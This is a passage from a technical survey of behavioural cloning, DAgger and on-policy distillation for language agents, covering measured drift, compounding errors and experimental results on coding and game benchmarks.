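A learner that asks for help can still have problems with long outputs, depending on how it combines the answers. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses a learner with several teachers. The learner's starting model also counts as a teacher if training penalises departures from it, so the analysis can apply when there is only one outside expert.

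Ordinary cloning minimises the *forward* KL divergence, which leads to a weighted average of the teachers' probabilities. On-policy distillation often minimises the *reverse* KL divergence, which leads to a weighted geometric mean. This mean is calculated by raising each teacher's probability to the power of its weight, multiplying the results and rescaling. The trained models can therefore differ considerably even if each reaches its target exactly.

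The geometric mean has an advantage over the ordinary average when one teacher, the expert, puts high probability on the correct response and the others spread their probability evenly. In an example with ten possible responses and a weight of 0.9 on the expert, the geometric mean gives the correct response a higher probability whenever the expert gives it more than about 76%. Di and colleagues suggest this as a reason why on-policy distillation tends to preserve earlier skills better than cloning.

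The geometric mean is also more vulnerable to a teacher that is confidently wrong. If the expert assigns the correct response a probability of 99%, the ordinary average assigns it at least 89%, whatever probability the other teacher assigns. The geometric mean assigns it 94% if the other teacher's probability is one in a million, but only 38% if it is $10^{-20}$. Probabilities that small are common for long responses, because a response's probability is the product of its token probabilities.

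Length can cause a reversal even without a misleading teacher. In another example, the expert chooses the correct first token with a probability of 99%. Its continuation is nearly certain after the correct token, but after the wrong one it chooses at random between two tokens at every position. The second teacher has a weight of 0.1 and always chooses at random. Under the geometric mean, the wrong first token gains probability because it has many roughly equally likely continuations. The probability of the correct first token is 98% for a one-token response, 85% for 40 tokens and less than half from 68 tokens on. Under the ordinary average, it is 94% at any length.

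These are properties of idealised targets, and Di and colleagues offer them as possible explanations for failures others have observed in practice. But they do show that the choice of divergence is separate from the decision to collect feedback on the learner's own states, and that a dependence on length which such feedback was meant to remove can return through the choice of divergence.

### Noise from the optimiser

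The log-loss theorem assumes that training finds the policy with the lowest loss. Foster and colleagues show that if training falls short, but the total log loss per recording is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, the bound rises by order $R\varepsilon$, with no factor of $T$. If the learner instead minimises the fraction of actions it gets wrong, the same kind of shortfall can add an error of order $RT\varepsilon$.

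In practice, small changes to the weights can still have large effects. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) cloned experts that controlled simulated walking robots. Cloning should have been easy, because they had plenty of recordings, the expert always acted the same way in a given state, and the learner could represent the expert exactly. The cloning loss fell smoothly during training, but the reward over 1,000 steps swung wildly, sometimes between one update of the weights and the next.

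The study tested 278 changes to the set-up to find the cause of the swings. Unlimited fresh data, larger models and the usual forms of regularisation didn't remove them. Larger training batches and a rapidly falling learning rate reduced them, which suggests that random variation between batches causes them. Each update moves the weights slightly in a random direction, and over a long episode the robot's movements amplify the difference.

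The most effective cheap remedy was to keep a running average of the weights and use that for the final policy:

$$\bar\theta_k = \beta\,\bar\theta_{k-1} + (1-\beta)\,\theta_k,$$

where $\theta_k$ are the weights after update $k$ and $\beta$ is slightly below 1. Block and colleagues also found benefits from averaging in a preliminary study of language models. They didn't test language agents, but the robots show that a smooth loss curve doesn't guarantee stable behaviour. Caccia and colleagues' trouble with choosing between versions of a web agent by validation loss could have a similar source, though they didn't test for it.

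### Continuous actions are a separate case

Some of the alarming results about compounding error apply only to robots, because they choose forces and positions rather than words. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error of a smooth, simple clone can grow exponentially with the horizon, even if the expert is also smooth and the system settles down on its own after a disturbance. The log-loss argument doesn't rule this out because it requires the learner to take exactly the expert's action most of the time, which is impossible when the action is a real number. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2026) shows that the robot can avoid this growth in stable systems by committing to several actions at a time, and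 in less stable ones by learning from an expert who demonstrates with some added noise.

Language agents write discrete tokens, so this exponential growth doesn't apply to them. Desktop agents that click on screen coordinates are the most similar to robots, but they write the coordinates as digits, and a click that is a few pixels off usually lands on the same button.

### Which premises a language agent meets

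On a favourable reading, most language agents satisfy the conditions for horizon-free cloning. They train with the log loss, use the same weights on every turn and often receive a single reward for winning. Learning is slower when the expert samples its actions, but it still doesn't depend on the horizon. If agents do badly on longer tasks, the cause on this reading is too few recordings or the difficulty of the tasks, and it makes sense to try more data or a larger model before changing the method. This reading fits best when the expert and learner share an architecture and the same inputs, as when the expert is the same model after reinforcement learning.

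Behavioural cloning looks less favourable given how people collect expert data. The expert is usually a much larger model or a person, and sometimes a program that can see the whole room, so it is doubtful that the learner can represent the expert's policy (realizability). The expert also makes mistakes, and filtering out failed episodes removes only some of them. The relevant horizon may be thousands of tokens, and a policy for long tasks is probably harder to represent than one for short tasks.

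The NetHack clones give some support to the second reading. Tuyls and colleagues suspected that the clones fell short of their expert because they lacked information it used, which would be a failure of realizability. GPT-2's success in ALFWorld is more encouraging, but those games are short and forgiving.

When a small agent learns from a large one, the premise most likely to fail is realizability, the assumption that the learner can represent the expert's policy. This problem needs different remedies from those for a noisy expert. If the expert makes scattered mistakes, new labels on the states the learner visits can correct for them. If realizability fails, the learner still can't reproduce the behaviour in those labels, although training on them may teach it to recover from its inevitable mistakes.

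## Measured drift and error accumulation in language agents

Researchers have begun to measure distribution shift, or *drift*, in language agents directly. Their results bear on whether a clone drifts from its expert and, separately, whether this drift causes failures.

### Drift during an episode

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues measured drift turn by turn in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*. Their learners were two coding agents, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, cloned from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They picked 10 programming tasks at random and collected 50 episodes from each model. At every turn, an embedding model converted the whole history so far into 4,096 numbers, chosen so that similar texts get similar numbers. They then fitted a Gaussian distribution, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, to groups of 10 histories from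 the learner ($L$) and from the expert ($E$), and calculated the Fréchet distance between the two. Its usual form is

$$d^2 = \|\mu_L - \mu_E\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_L + \Sigma_E - 2(\Sigma_L\Sigma_E)^{1/2}\big).$$

The first term grows as the average histories move apart, and the second as their spreads become less alike.

The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until about turn 30 and then kept rising steadily. The distance between different samples of the expert's own episodes stayed very low, so random variation doesn't explain the rise.

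Some of the rise may still be harmless. Embeddings reflect wording as well as content, so a learner that describes the same moves differently will look further from the expert. Earlier differences also stay in the history, so if the learner reads an irrelevant file on turn 12 and does everything right afterwards, the distance on turn 40 still includes that detour. Only unfinished episodes reach late turns, so if the expert has finished the easy tasks by turn 40 and the learner hasn't, the comparison is partly between different tasks. The measurement also doesn't separate successful episodes from failed ones, so it can't show whether the drift affected the outcome.

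### Disagreement with the expert in the learner's own states

Li and colleagues, who studied DAgger for coding agents, measured how far the learner's token probabilities were from the expert's in states the learner had reached by itself. They had a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model attempt 100 programming tasks once each. At each token they calculated the reverse KL divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_e) = \sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid c)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid c)}{\pi_e(v \mid c)},$$

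where $c$ is the text so far, $v$ runs over the possible next tokens and $\pi_e$ is the expert. The result is 0 when the two models agree exactly.

Under cloning, average disagreement fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to about 0.126. These changes came with increasing amounts of training data, so they don't show disagreement growing from turn to turn within an episode. Li and colleagues attribute the later rise to distribution shift, which is supported by the figure staying near 0.10 when training also used states the learner had reached. But overfitting could produce a similar rise. Distinguishing the two would require the same measurement in the expert's states. If disagreement kept falling there while it rose in the learner's states, distribution shift would be the better explanation.

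Like validation loss, this average includes harmless differences in wording and can barely reflect the few tokens that decide an episode. If one token in a thousand has a divergence of 5, it adds only 0.005 to the average. The divergence could even be low while the learner is stuck repeating a command, because an expert given a history with the same command five times in a row may also predict a sixth.

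The divergence figures don't closely match task success either. A learner partway through on-policy distillation had about the same divergence as the clone at the end of its training (0.126), but solved only 9 of 100 held-out tasks, compared with the clone's 15. That gap is small enough to be partly chance.

### Whether drift explains the failures

One of the episodes that Lauffer and colleagues collected shows harmful drift. The task was to repair a configuration-file checker that wrongly rejected a list of files to ignore. The learner opened the right file early, then spent most of its 29 turns reading that file and two others in 50-line pieces, starting again when it reached the end. When Claude took over, it read the remaining lines, found the bug, wrote a script to reproduce it and fixed it. The learner's position was therefore still recoverable, though the learner couldn't recover from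 it alone.

When Claude took over from the larger learner at a random point in the first 30 turns, 62.3% of episodes succeeded, compared with 36% when the learner worked alone. The figures may come from slightly different sets of tasks, all of which a language model had solved before.

Loops are the most visible sign of drift, but they account for a minority of failures. Lauffer and colleagues had GPT-5 classify their agents' failed episodes. After cloning on 3,000 more recordings, the larger learner failed 64% of its test tasks. About 14% of those failures were loops that ended without a submitted solution, and 43% were submitted solutions that were wrong. Some of the wrong solutions may have started with an early misreading, which GPT-5 could have missed because it was given only the last 20 turns.

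Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues (2026), in *LUMINA*, looked for causes of failure by giving agents perfect help with one part of a task and measuring how much their success improved. They used three simple games in which a program can always work out the best move. In ListWorld, the agent removes unwanted items from a list, from left to right. In TreeWorld, it searches a branching structure for a particular value, and in GridWorld, it crosses a grid while avoiding holes. The help was a suggested next step, an exact description of the current situation, or that description in place of the whole history. The main agents were Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, given prompts and examples but not trained by cloning on these games.

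Success fell steeply as the games got longer, although most moves were right. In some settings the agents chose a best move more than 60% of the time but almost never won. A single wrong removal loses ListWorld, so an agent with constant 60% accuracy would win a ten-move game only 0.6% of the time. The gap between move accuracy and success therefore isn't, on its own, evidence of compounding error.

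Replacing the history is the kind of help most relevant to drift, because the agent no longer sees its earlier mistakes. It helped the two smaller Qwen3 models and harmed the two larger ones. It raised success most in ListWorld and lowered it in GridWorld, where an agent can use a record of where it has been. But it removes the rest of the history too, so we can't tell whether the smaller models had trouble with their errors or just with long histories. Suggesting the next step helped models of every size by about the same amount.

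### A model's own errors in its context

Editing a model's history makes it possible to separate the effect of earlier errors from the effect of the history's length. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. On each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, so a mistake on turn 5 didn't by itself make turn 6 wrong.

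Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma models in this test completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. If a model has constant accuracy $p$ on each turn, its chance of having made no mistakes falls to one half after $\ln 0.5 / \ln p$ turns, which is 69 turns at 99% accuracy. The models fell short of this because their per-turn accuracy declined as the episode went on.

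Sinha and colleagues then rewrote the earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy on turn 100 was below its starting value, so length alone lowered accuracy. Adding errors lowered it further, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after 100 error-free turns, but errors in the history still made them less accurate, possibly because training on text teaches a model to continue in the same manner, and a series of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong one.

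The Qwen3 thinking models, which reason at length before they answer, didn't show this effect even when every earlier answer was wrong. In the reasoning that Sinha and colleagues inspected, these models didn't refer back to their earlier answers. Models without thinking improved when the researchers kept only the most recent turns. That works for a running total, but an agent in the egg game has to remember that it has picked up the egg.

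Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, ran a comparable test in ALFWorld with an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The model won 40.1% of episodes that contained no failed commands, but only 6.7% of those in which failed commands and error messages made up at least 40% of the text. Differences in task difficulty could explain the gap.

To measure how much the text itself contributed, Wang and colleagues paused episodes a quarter or half of the way through and inserted failed commands that had no effect on the room. The agent then continued with the same number of actions left. In a comparison group, they inserted equally long turns that contained no failure. The table gives the change in success rate in percentage points.

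| Turns inserted | Failures, a quarter of the way | Neutral turns, a quarter of the way | Failures, halfway | Neutral turns, halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.7 | −0.9 | −4.3 | −2.3 |
| 2 | −5.7 | −3.8 | −6.0 | −3.0 |
| 3 | −8.2 | −5.6 | −8.8 | −5.9 |

Inserted failures lowered success by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral text did. This extra harm didn't grow steadily with the number of failures, and with three inserted turns, neutral text caused about two thirds as much loss as failures did. Errors in the context therefore harm an agent, but by much less than the 33-point gap between the natural episodes might suggest. The experiment doesn't measure the harm a real mistake can do by changing the room. Deleting the two most recent failures raised success by 13.6 to 20 points, but it also shortened the history and was possible only in episodes with at least two failures.

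Recovering from one error may also help an agent recover from later ones. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 56.8% of later ones. The rate was 76.0% for later errors of the same type and 47.5% for those of a different type. The agents may have reused a fix that had worked before, or some types of error may be easy to fix every time.

*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports that models point out a wrong claim more often when it appears to come from an outside source than when the same words appear in their own reasoning. Prompting the models to distrust themselves didn't have the same effect. The models often worked out the right answer without saying that the earlier claim was wrong, so an agent can leave a mistake in its context even when it is able to recognise it.

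None of these experiments compared a model before and after cloning. Cloning could worsen the problem if the expert's recordings contain few mistakes, or reduce it if they include many recoveries.

### Constant or rising failure rates

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes that an agent's risk of failure is the same for every minute a person would need to do the task. If mistakes lead to more mistakes, the risk should instead rise as the agent works. Ord used results from the evaluation organisation METR, which had tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research, and recorded how long each task takes people. The constant-risk model fitted these results about as well as METR's own curve. It predicts that an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks will complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. It also predicts that the task length at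 which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is 32% of the length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%.

Later work fitted a more flexible curve for the chance of success on a task of length $t$,

$$S(t) = \exp\{-(t/s)^\kappa\},$$

where $s$ sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if $\kappa = 1$, falls during a task if $\kappa$ is lower and rises if it is higher. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis by Hamilton that put $\kappa$ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. In 2026 Ord withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis and concluded that the rate falls as a task goes on.

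However, a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make a constant failure rate look like a falling one, as Ord noted in 2025. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per turn and the other half 10%. The average success rate is 63% for 10-turn tasks, 47% for 20 turns and 34% for 40 turns. A single constant rate that gave 63% at 10 turns would give only 39% at 20 turns and 15% at 40. Zhao proves that a fitted $\kappa$ below 1 can occur even when the failure rate rises within every task.

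Repeated attempts at the same tasks also help show whether the failure rate rises during a task. If the rate is constant, four attempts at a 15-minute task carry as much risk as one attempt at a one-hour task of the same difficulty. The task length at which all four attempts succeed half the time should then be a quarter of the length at which a single attempt does. If the rate rises during a task, the difference should be smaller, because four short attempts avoid the riskier late stages. In METR's data, according to an analysis that Zhao cites, the length for four attempts was shorter by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4. In Zhao's model, this corresponds to a clearly rising rate within each task, with a $\kappa$ of about 1.6.

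This inference assumes that the first 15 minutes of a one-hour task are no harder than a 15-minute task. Zhao tested that assumption in four experiments on two open reasoning models, using generated tasks in which a program could check every step. In all four, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. The longer lists in the prompt were the largest cause. A long task can therefore be harder from the start, and an analysis that uses only final outcomes can wrongly show the risk of error rising during the task. For one of the models, such analyses showed steeper rises than step-by-step scoring of the same attempts.

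The data fit a rising failure rate better than a constant one, but the evidence is much stronger for models that answer without thinking first. Sinha and colleagues observed the rise in those models turn by turn. For agents on realistic tasks, the evidence comes from repeated attempts, and some or all of the apparent rise may reflect difficulty present from the first step. Assuming a constant rate is still a reasonable rule of thumb for predicting success on somewhat longer tasks. Even a confirmed rise wouldn't show that drift was the cause, because long histories and harder late stages can also raise the failure rate.

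## Training on the learner's own states

A cloned agent has few examples of what to do after its own mistakes. One remedy is to let it make those mistakes and ask the expert what it should have done instead. The classical bound that accounts for recoverability also depends on the agent's error rate in the states it reaches itself.

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues designed DAgger to lower that error rate. Applied to the egg game, it works as follows:

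1. The expert plays a batch of games, and the learner trains on them by ordinary cloning.
2. The learner plays a new batch. In one game it finds no egg at the sink, opens two empty cabinets and then goes back to the first one.
3. The expert goes through each game and writes down what it would have done at every turn. After the second empty cabinet, its label might be to go to the garbage can. Nobody carries out these labels, because the game continues with the learner's own actions.
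4. The trainer adds the new labels to the old ones, and the learner trains on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a number of rounds, and the trainer keeps the version that does best in validation.

In step 2, the expert can also take some of the turns. In round $i$, the policy that plays is

$$\pi_i = \beta_i\,\pi^* + (1-\beta_i)\,\hat\pi_i,$$

where $\pi^*$ is the expert, $\hat\pi_i$ is the current learner and $\beta_i$ is the expert's share of the turns. The first round has $\beta_1 = 1$. The simplest schedule then sets $\beta$ to 0, and another lets it shrink by a constant factor each round. Some help early on can be useful because a weak learner may get stuck in places that a better one would never visit. In the platform game Super Mario Bros., halving $\beta$ each round took the character slightly further than dropping it to 0 at once (3,030 against 2,980, on stages about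 4,250 long). Multiplying it by 0.9 each round made learning clearly slower.

The guarantee holds only if the average of $\beta$ over all rounds approaches 0. Even a small expert share changes the episodes a great deal. With $\beta = 0.1$, 99.5% of 50-turn games contain at least one expert turn.

In the Mario experiment, the extra labels also covered situations missing from the expert's own games. The expert always jumped over obstacles from some distance away, so a clone that ended up right against one had no example to follow and often stayed there. More expert games didn't help. DAgger's learner got stuck in the same places at first, received labels there and learned to get out. In a racing game where a clone kept falling off the track, DAgger's learner almost never fell after five rounds of one lap each (about 1,000 labelled images) and never fell after 15. Both learners were simple linear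 models, much smaller than any language agent.

### What DAgger guarantees and what it costs

Let $\varepsilon_N$ be the lowest average error that any single policy in the learner's class achieves on all the states collected over $N$ rounds. If each round has unlimited games and $N$ is of order $\mu T$, ignoring logarithms, then at least one of the policies DAgger produces satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*) \le \mu T \varepsilon_N + O(1),$$

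where $J$ is the expected total cost and $\mu$ is recoverability. With only a few games per round, the number of rounds needed rises to order $\mu^2T^2$. For 50 turns and $\mu = 2$, that is of order 10,000 before any constants.

The proof requires a strongly convex loss, which rules out neural networks. The bound is also useful only if $\varepsilon_N$ is small, so DAgger still requires a learner that can represent the expert. If the expert can see where the egg is and the learner can't, more rounds won't make the expert's labels predictable.

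Training on the learner's own states requires one expert label for every turn the learner plays, so a thousand games of 50 turns need 50,000 labels. Human desktop recordings cost about five cents per turn. At that rate the labels would cost $2,500, and probably more in practice, because someone labelling another player's game first has to work out what is going on. A language model expert has to read the whole history before each label. If an episode grows steadily to 20,000 tokens, rereading it at each of 50 turns adds up to about 500,000 tokens, although storing the computation for the part already read avoids most of this.

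In return, DAgger copes better with an expert that makes occasional mistakes, as Sriraman and colleagues showed for learners that query a noisy expert.

### AggreVaTe

DAgger treats every disagreement with the expert as equally bad. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, show how this can go wrong with the example of a learner driving near a cliff. If the learner drives off the edge, the expert's label from then on is always to go straight, which is very easy to predict. A method that counts only agreement with the expert could therefore settle on driving off the cliff.

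Their alternative, AggreVaTe (aggregate values to imitate), scores actions by their consequences. The learner plays up to a random turn $t$ and then tries some action. The expert plays the rest of the episode, and the trainer records the total cost $Q$ from turn $t$ onwards. Over many episodes, the learner trains to choose actions with a low expected $Q$. In the egg game, DAgger would penalise opening a useless cabinet on turn 3, but AggreVaTe would score it the same as going straight to the garbage can, because the expert wins either way.

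The drawback is that a whole episode of expert play yields only one number about one action. In the simplest version, which tries actions at random, the error bound also grows with the square root of the number of possible actions, so the bound is useless for an agent whose actions can be any short piece of text.

$Q$ can also mislead, because it is calculated as if the expert takes over afterwards. Ross and Bagnell give the example of two roads to the same destination, a short, narrow one with a cliff on either side and a long, safe one. The expert can drive the narrow road safely, so $Q$ gives that road the lower cost. A learner that follows $Q$ but can't steer well enough will take the narrow road and fall off, even though it could have managed the safe one.

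Researchers working on language agents have borrowed AggreVaTe's order of play, in which the learner starts and the expert finishes, but they train the learner on the expert's actions instead of on AggreVaTe's costs.

### On-policy expert corrections

Lauffer and colleagues measured the drift of coding agents as part of a study of this approach, *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*. The learner starts a programming task, and the expert takes over at a turn chosen at random between 0 and 30. The system converts the history to the expert's usual format without indicating that another model wrote the opening. If the final code passes the tests, the learner trains on the expert's turns. The learner's own turns stay in the context but are masked from the loss.

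The larger learner was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model already trained on 2,000 trajectories from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was also the expert. Lauffer and colleagues tested the learner on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming issues.

| Further training data | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 2,000 expert trajectories | 34.4% |
| 3,000 expert trajectories | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 expert trajectories | 39.0% |
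| 961 corrections and 2,000 expert trajectories | 40.0% |

The fairest comparison is between the two largest sets, which are almost the same size. The model trained with corrections in place of about a third of the expert trajectories solved 20 more issues, a gain of four percentage points. The standard error of that difference is about three points, or somewhat less because both models attempted the same issues, so the gain is probably real but could be much smaller or larger.

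Without the mask, this learner's best mixture scored 31.8% instead of 40.0%, almost no improvement on the starting model. The episodes succeeded only because Claude took over, and training on the learner's earlier turns would teach it to repeat mistakes such as the repeated file reading in the configuration-file episode. The mask made no difference for a seven-billion-parameter learner with a different expert and test set.

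A second safeguard removes repetitive episodes even when they pass the tests. Some tasks are easy enough that an agent can waste dozens of turns and still succeed, and each of those nearly identical turns adds to the loss. The filter discards an episode if the agent takes exactly the same action three times in a row or issues 20 consecutive file-reading commands. It removed only 3.6% of the larger learner's training episodes, but without it the score fell from 40.0% to 36.4%. It removed 8.5% of the smaller learner's episodes, and without it the score fell from 17% to 11%, below the 13.3% that learner scored before training.

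Lauffer and colleagues also trained both learners on their own successful attempts, without the expert. This barely helped the smaller learner and made the larger one much worse. The benefit of the corrections therefore seems to depend on the expert's actions as well as the learner's states.

The best time for a takeover is less clear. Training sets with takeovers at turns 0–6, 7–15 and 16–30 led to scores of 31.0%, 32.4% and 32.6%. The paper concludes that later takeovers are better, but the highest and lowest scores differ by eight issues out of 500, and each set contained only 372 corrections.

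This method lacks DAgger's theoretical guarantee. The expert shows how to recover from the point of takeover but doesn't label the turns that led to the trouble. However, the method produces a complete episode that a test suite can check, whereas DAgger's separate labels have no outcome to check.

### DAgger for coding agents

Li and colleagues also measured disagreement between learner and expert, but they kept the expert's label for every turn, whichever of the two had acted. Their expert was a Qwen3 coding model with 30 billion parameters, and their learners were Qwen3 models with four and eight billion. In each of five rounds, learner and expert shared the turns in 512 programming tasks. A second version used AggreVaTe's order of acting, in which the learner acted for up to 40 turns before the expert finished the task. The table gives success rates on 466 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench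 Verified.

| Training | 4B learner | 8B learner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Cloning successful expert runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Learner starts, expert finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The methods rank in the same order for both learners, which makes the ranking more believable than either learner's results alone would. DAgger leads on-policy distillation by 18 issues for the smaller learner and 17 for the larger, both a little over one standard error.

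The GRPO result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general. GRPO trained on 293 tasks, while the other methods drew on a pool of 2,338. It made eight attempts at each task on each of three passes, or about 7,000 attempts, so it had plenty of practice but on a narrow set of tasks. Its gain on the smaller learner was two issues.

The comparison with cloning is also somewhat uneven. Cloning used one expert attempt at each of the 2,338 tasks and kept the 684 that passed the tests. DAgger collected up to 2,560 episodes and kept every one that ended in a valid submission, whether or not the code was right. Some of its advantage may therefore come from more varied recordings. Li and colleagues also compared the methods on equal numbers of training samples, using 100 of the test issues. Cloning peaked at 20% and then fell to 19%, while DAgger reached 26%. This makes the number of training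 samples a less likely explanation for DAgger's advantage, though cloning still had only 684 different recordings to learn from.

**The learners rarely acted for long without the expert.** The expert's share of the turns fell from 100% to 80%, then to 60% for the last three rounds. At 60%, the learner acts for fewer than two turns in a row on average, and an episode of 20 turns without expert help practically never occurs. The training states were therefore mostly on the expert's path, with frequent short detours. The results are good evidence for labelling such detours, but they don't show how well DAgger would work with the expert's share near 0, as the theory requires.

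Cloning had mostly taught these agents to submit a solution. Before training, the smaller learner submitted one for 52.1% of the issues. Cloning raised this to 97.6%, and DAgger to 97.9%. DAgger's additional successes therefore came from better solutions.

### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, the learner plays the entire episode and the expert scores it token by token. The usual objective is the reverse KL divergence, the same quantity Li and colleagues used to measure disagreement:

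$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t)\,\|\,\pi_e(\cdot \mid h_t)\big)\Big],$$

where $\pi_e$ is the expert. Each update treats the histories as fixed, so training doesn't account for how a change in one action would alter later observations.

In practice, one can estimate the gradient from the tokens the learner wrote. Each token $y$ then gets the coefficient

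$$\log \pi_e(y \mid c) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid c),$$

where $c$ is the text before it. This takes the place of the advantage in reinforcement learning. If the learner wrote a token with probability 0.5 and the expert would have given it 0.05, the coefficient is −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. If the expert would have given it 0.9, the coefficient is +0.6. Unlike GRPO, distillation gives each token its own score, even after a single failed attempt.

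The expert scores the whole finished episode in one pass, so it doesn't have to generate any text. But the trainer needs the expert's token probabilities, whereas DAgger and on-policy expert corrections need only the text of the expert's actions.

A weak learner makes poor use of this feedback at first. Li and colleagues began distillation from a model that solved 5% of their held-out tasks, so the expert mostly scored failing attempts. A low score marks a move as bad but doesn't demonstrate the rest of a successful episode, whereas DAgger's first round consists entirely of expert play. After about 3,000 training samples, the distilled learner solved 13% of the 100 test issues, compared with 20% for DAgger.

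The problem can also get worse within an episode. In *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured the expert's perplexity on the learner's text, which is higher when the expert gives the text a lower probability. Perplexity rose from turn to turn, and training from step 100 to step 200 reduced it only slightly. They attribute the rise to the learner's early mistakes, which lead to situations unfamiliar to the expert, where its scores become unreliable. *TCOD* (2026) also reports that the probabilities the expert assigns fall from turn to turn.

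But perplexity may also be high because the learner's action is plainly wrong, in which case the learner needs the low score. Measuring how evenly the expert spreads its own probabilities would help to distinguish this case from one where the expert can't give useful guidance, because the learner can still learn from an expert that is confident in a different action but not from one that has no preference.

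Changing the training procedure provides better evidence. Li, Zheng and colleagues let the expert take some of the turns, as in DAgger. The expert's share starts at 100%, falls smoothly to 0 over the first 80% of training and stays there. The loss is the reverse KL divergence on the learner's turns and the forward KL divergence on the expert's. The forward divergence penalises the learner for neglecting anything the expert tends to do, including actions the learner would never have tried. They distilled a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into three smaller ones on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop. The average success rate was 25.5% higher in relative terms than with ordinary on-policy distillation, and 32.8% higher for the smallest learner, which had 0.6 billion parameters. If poor early attempts are the cause, it makes sense that the weakest learner gained most, however the perplexity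 is interpreted.

Other methods also avoid scoring hopeless stretches of play. *TCOD* starts with short stretches of an episode and gradually lengthens them. *SAGE-OPD* (2026) argues that distilling every turn equally can be suboptimal, and selects which turns to use and how much to rely on the expert's scores for them. *SCOPE* (2026) uses no separate expert. The learner reviews its own attempts, identifies the steps where it went wrong and writes advice for them. The same model then scores the original actions with that advice in its context.

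Poor early attempts are less of a problem when the learner is already competent. Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with 314 billion parameters that learned from seven specialists in areas such as mathematics, software engineering and tool use. Each specialist was produced by further training the same general model that later became the learner. The learner played the episodes, and the specialist for each area scored them. The training used no reward for success. Realizability is also less of a concern than with a much larger expert, because the specialists share the learner's architecture.

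### Correcting only the earliest error

If the learner makes only one serious mistake in an episode, labelling every turn is wasteful. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes SCoRe, a method that corrects one step at a time. The learner first clones a small set of expert recordings and then attempts new tasks. When an attempt fails, the expert reads all of it, finds the earliest error and rewrites that step. The learner continues from there. If it fails again, the expert corrects the next error, up to five times. Success suggests that the corrections were sound, and the corrected episode is added to the training data.

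Most tasks that needed help needed only one correction. A correction used about 800 tokens for a mathematics task and 1,260 for a search task, counting both what the expert read and what it wrote.

The learner was Qwen2.5 7B and the expert was Qwen2.5 72B. The tasks were mathematics problems with a code interpreter and factual questions with a search engine. A clone trained on full expert recordings averaged 43.0 across eight benchmarks. A learner trained on corrected episodes averaged 46.1, although it saw full expert recordings for only a fifth of the training tasks. Adding reinforcement learning that started just before each corrected error, with partial credit for matching the expert's correction, raised this to 52.3, slightly above the expert's 51.1. The score was 48.4 when reinforcement learning started from the beginning of the task instead, and 49.7 without the partial credit.

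SCoRe trains on the learner's own turns, which Lauffer and colleagues found very damaging. SCoRe probably avoids this damage because the expert has checked the turns before its correction and found no errors in them. When the expert takes over at a random point instead, the learner's earlier turns may contain any amount of aimless reading.

Lyu and colleagues also give a bound on the total cost that grows linearly with the horizon, whereas the classical bound for cloning grows quadratically. This is less of an advance than it seems, because the cost counts the learner's mistakes and the bound assumes that the learner makes a mistake on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of turns in the states it reaches itself. A total of at most $\varepsilon T$ then follows almost by definition. The difficult part is achieving a small $\varepsilon$ in those states, and the bound doesn't show that correcting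 the earliest error achieves this. Lyu and colleagues call the result conditional. Their experiments don't settle whether the method works on long tasks either, because episodes were limited to eight steps.

Motif Technologies used a related procedure to prepare data for cloning. The developers had a preliminary model attempt agent tasks and searched its failed episodes for decisions that were likely to go wrong. They then collected corrected actions for similar situations, given the history up to that point. They trained the final model on these corrections together with complete episodes.

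### Learning from outcomes without new labels

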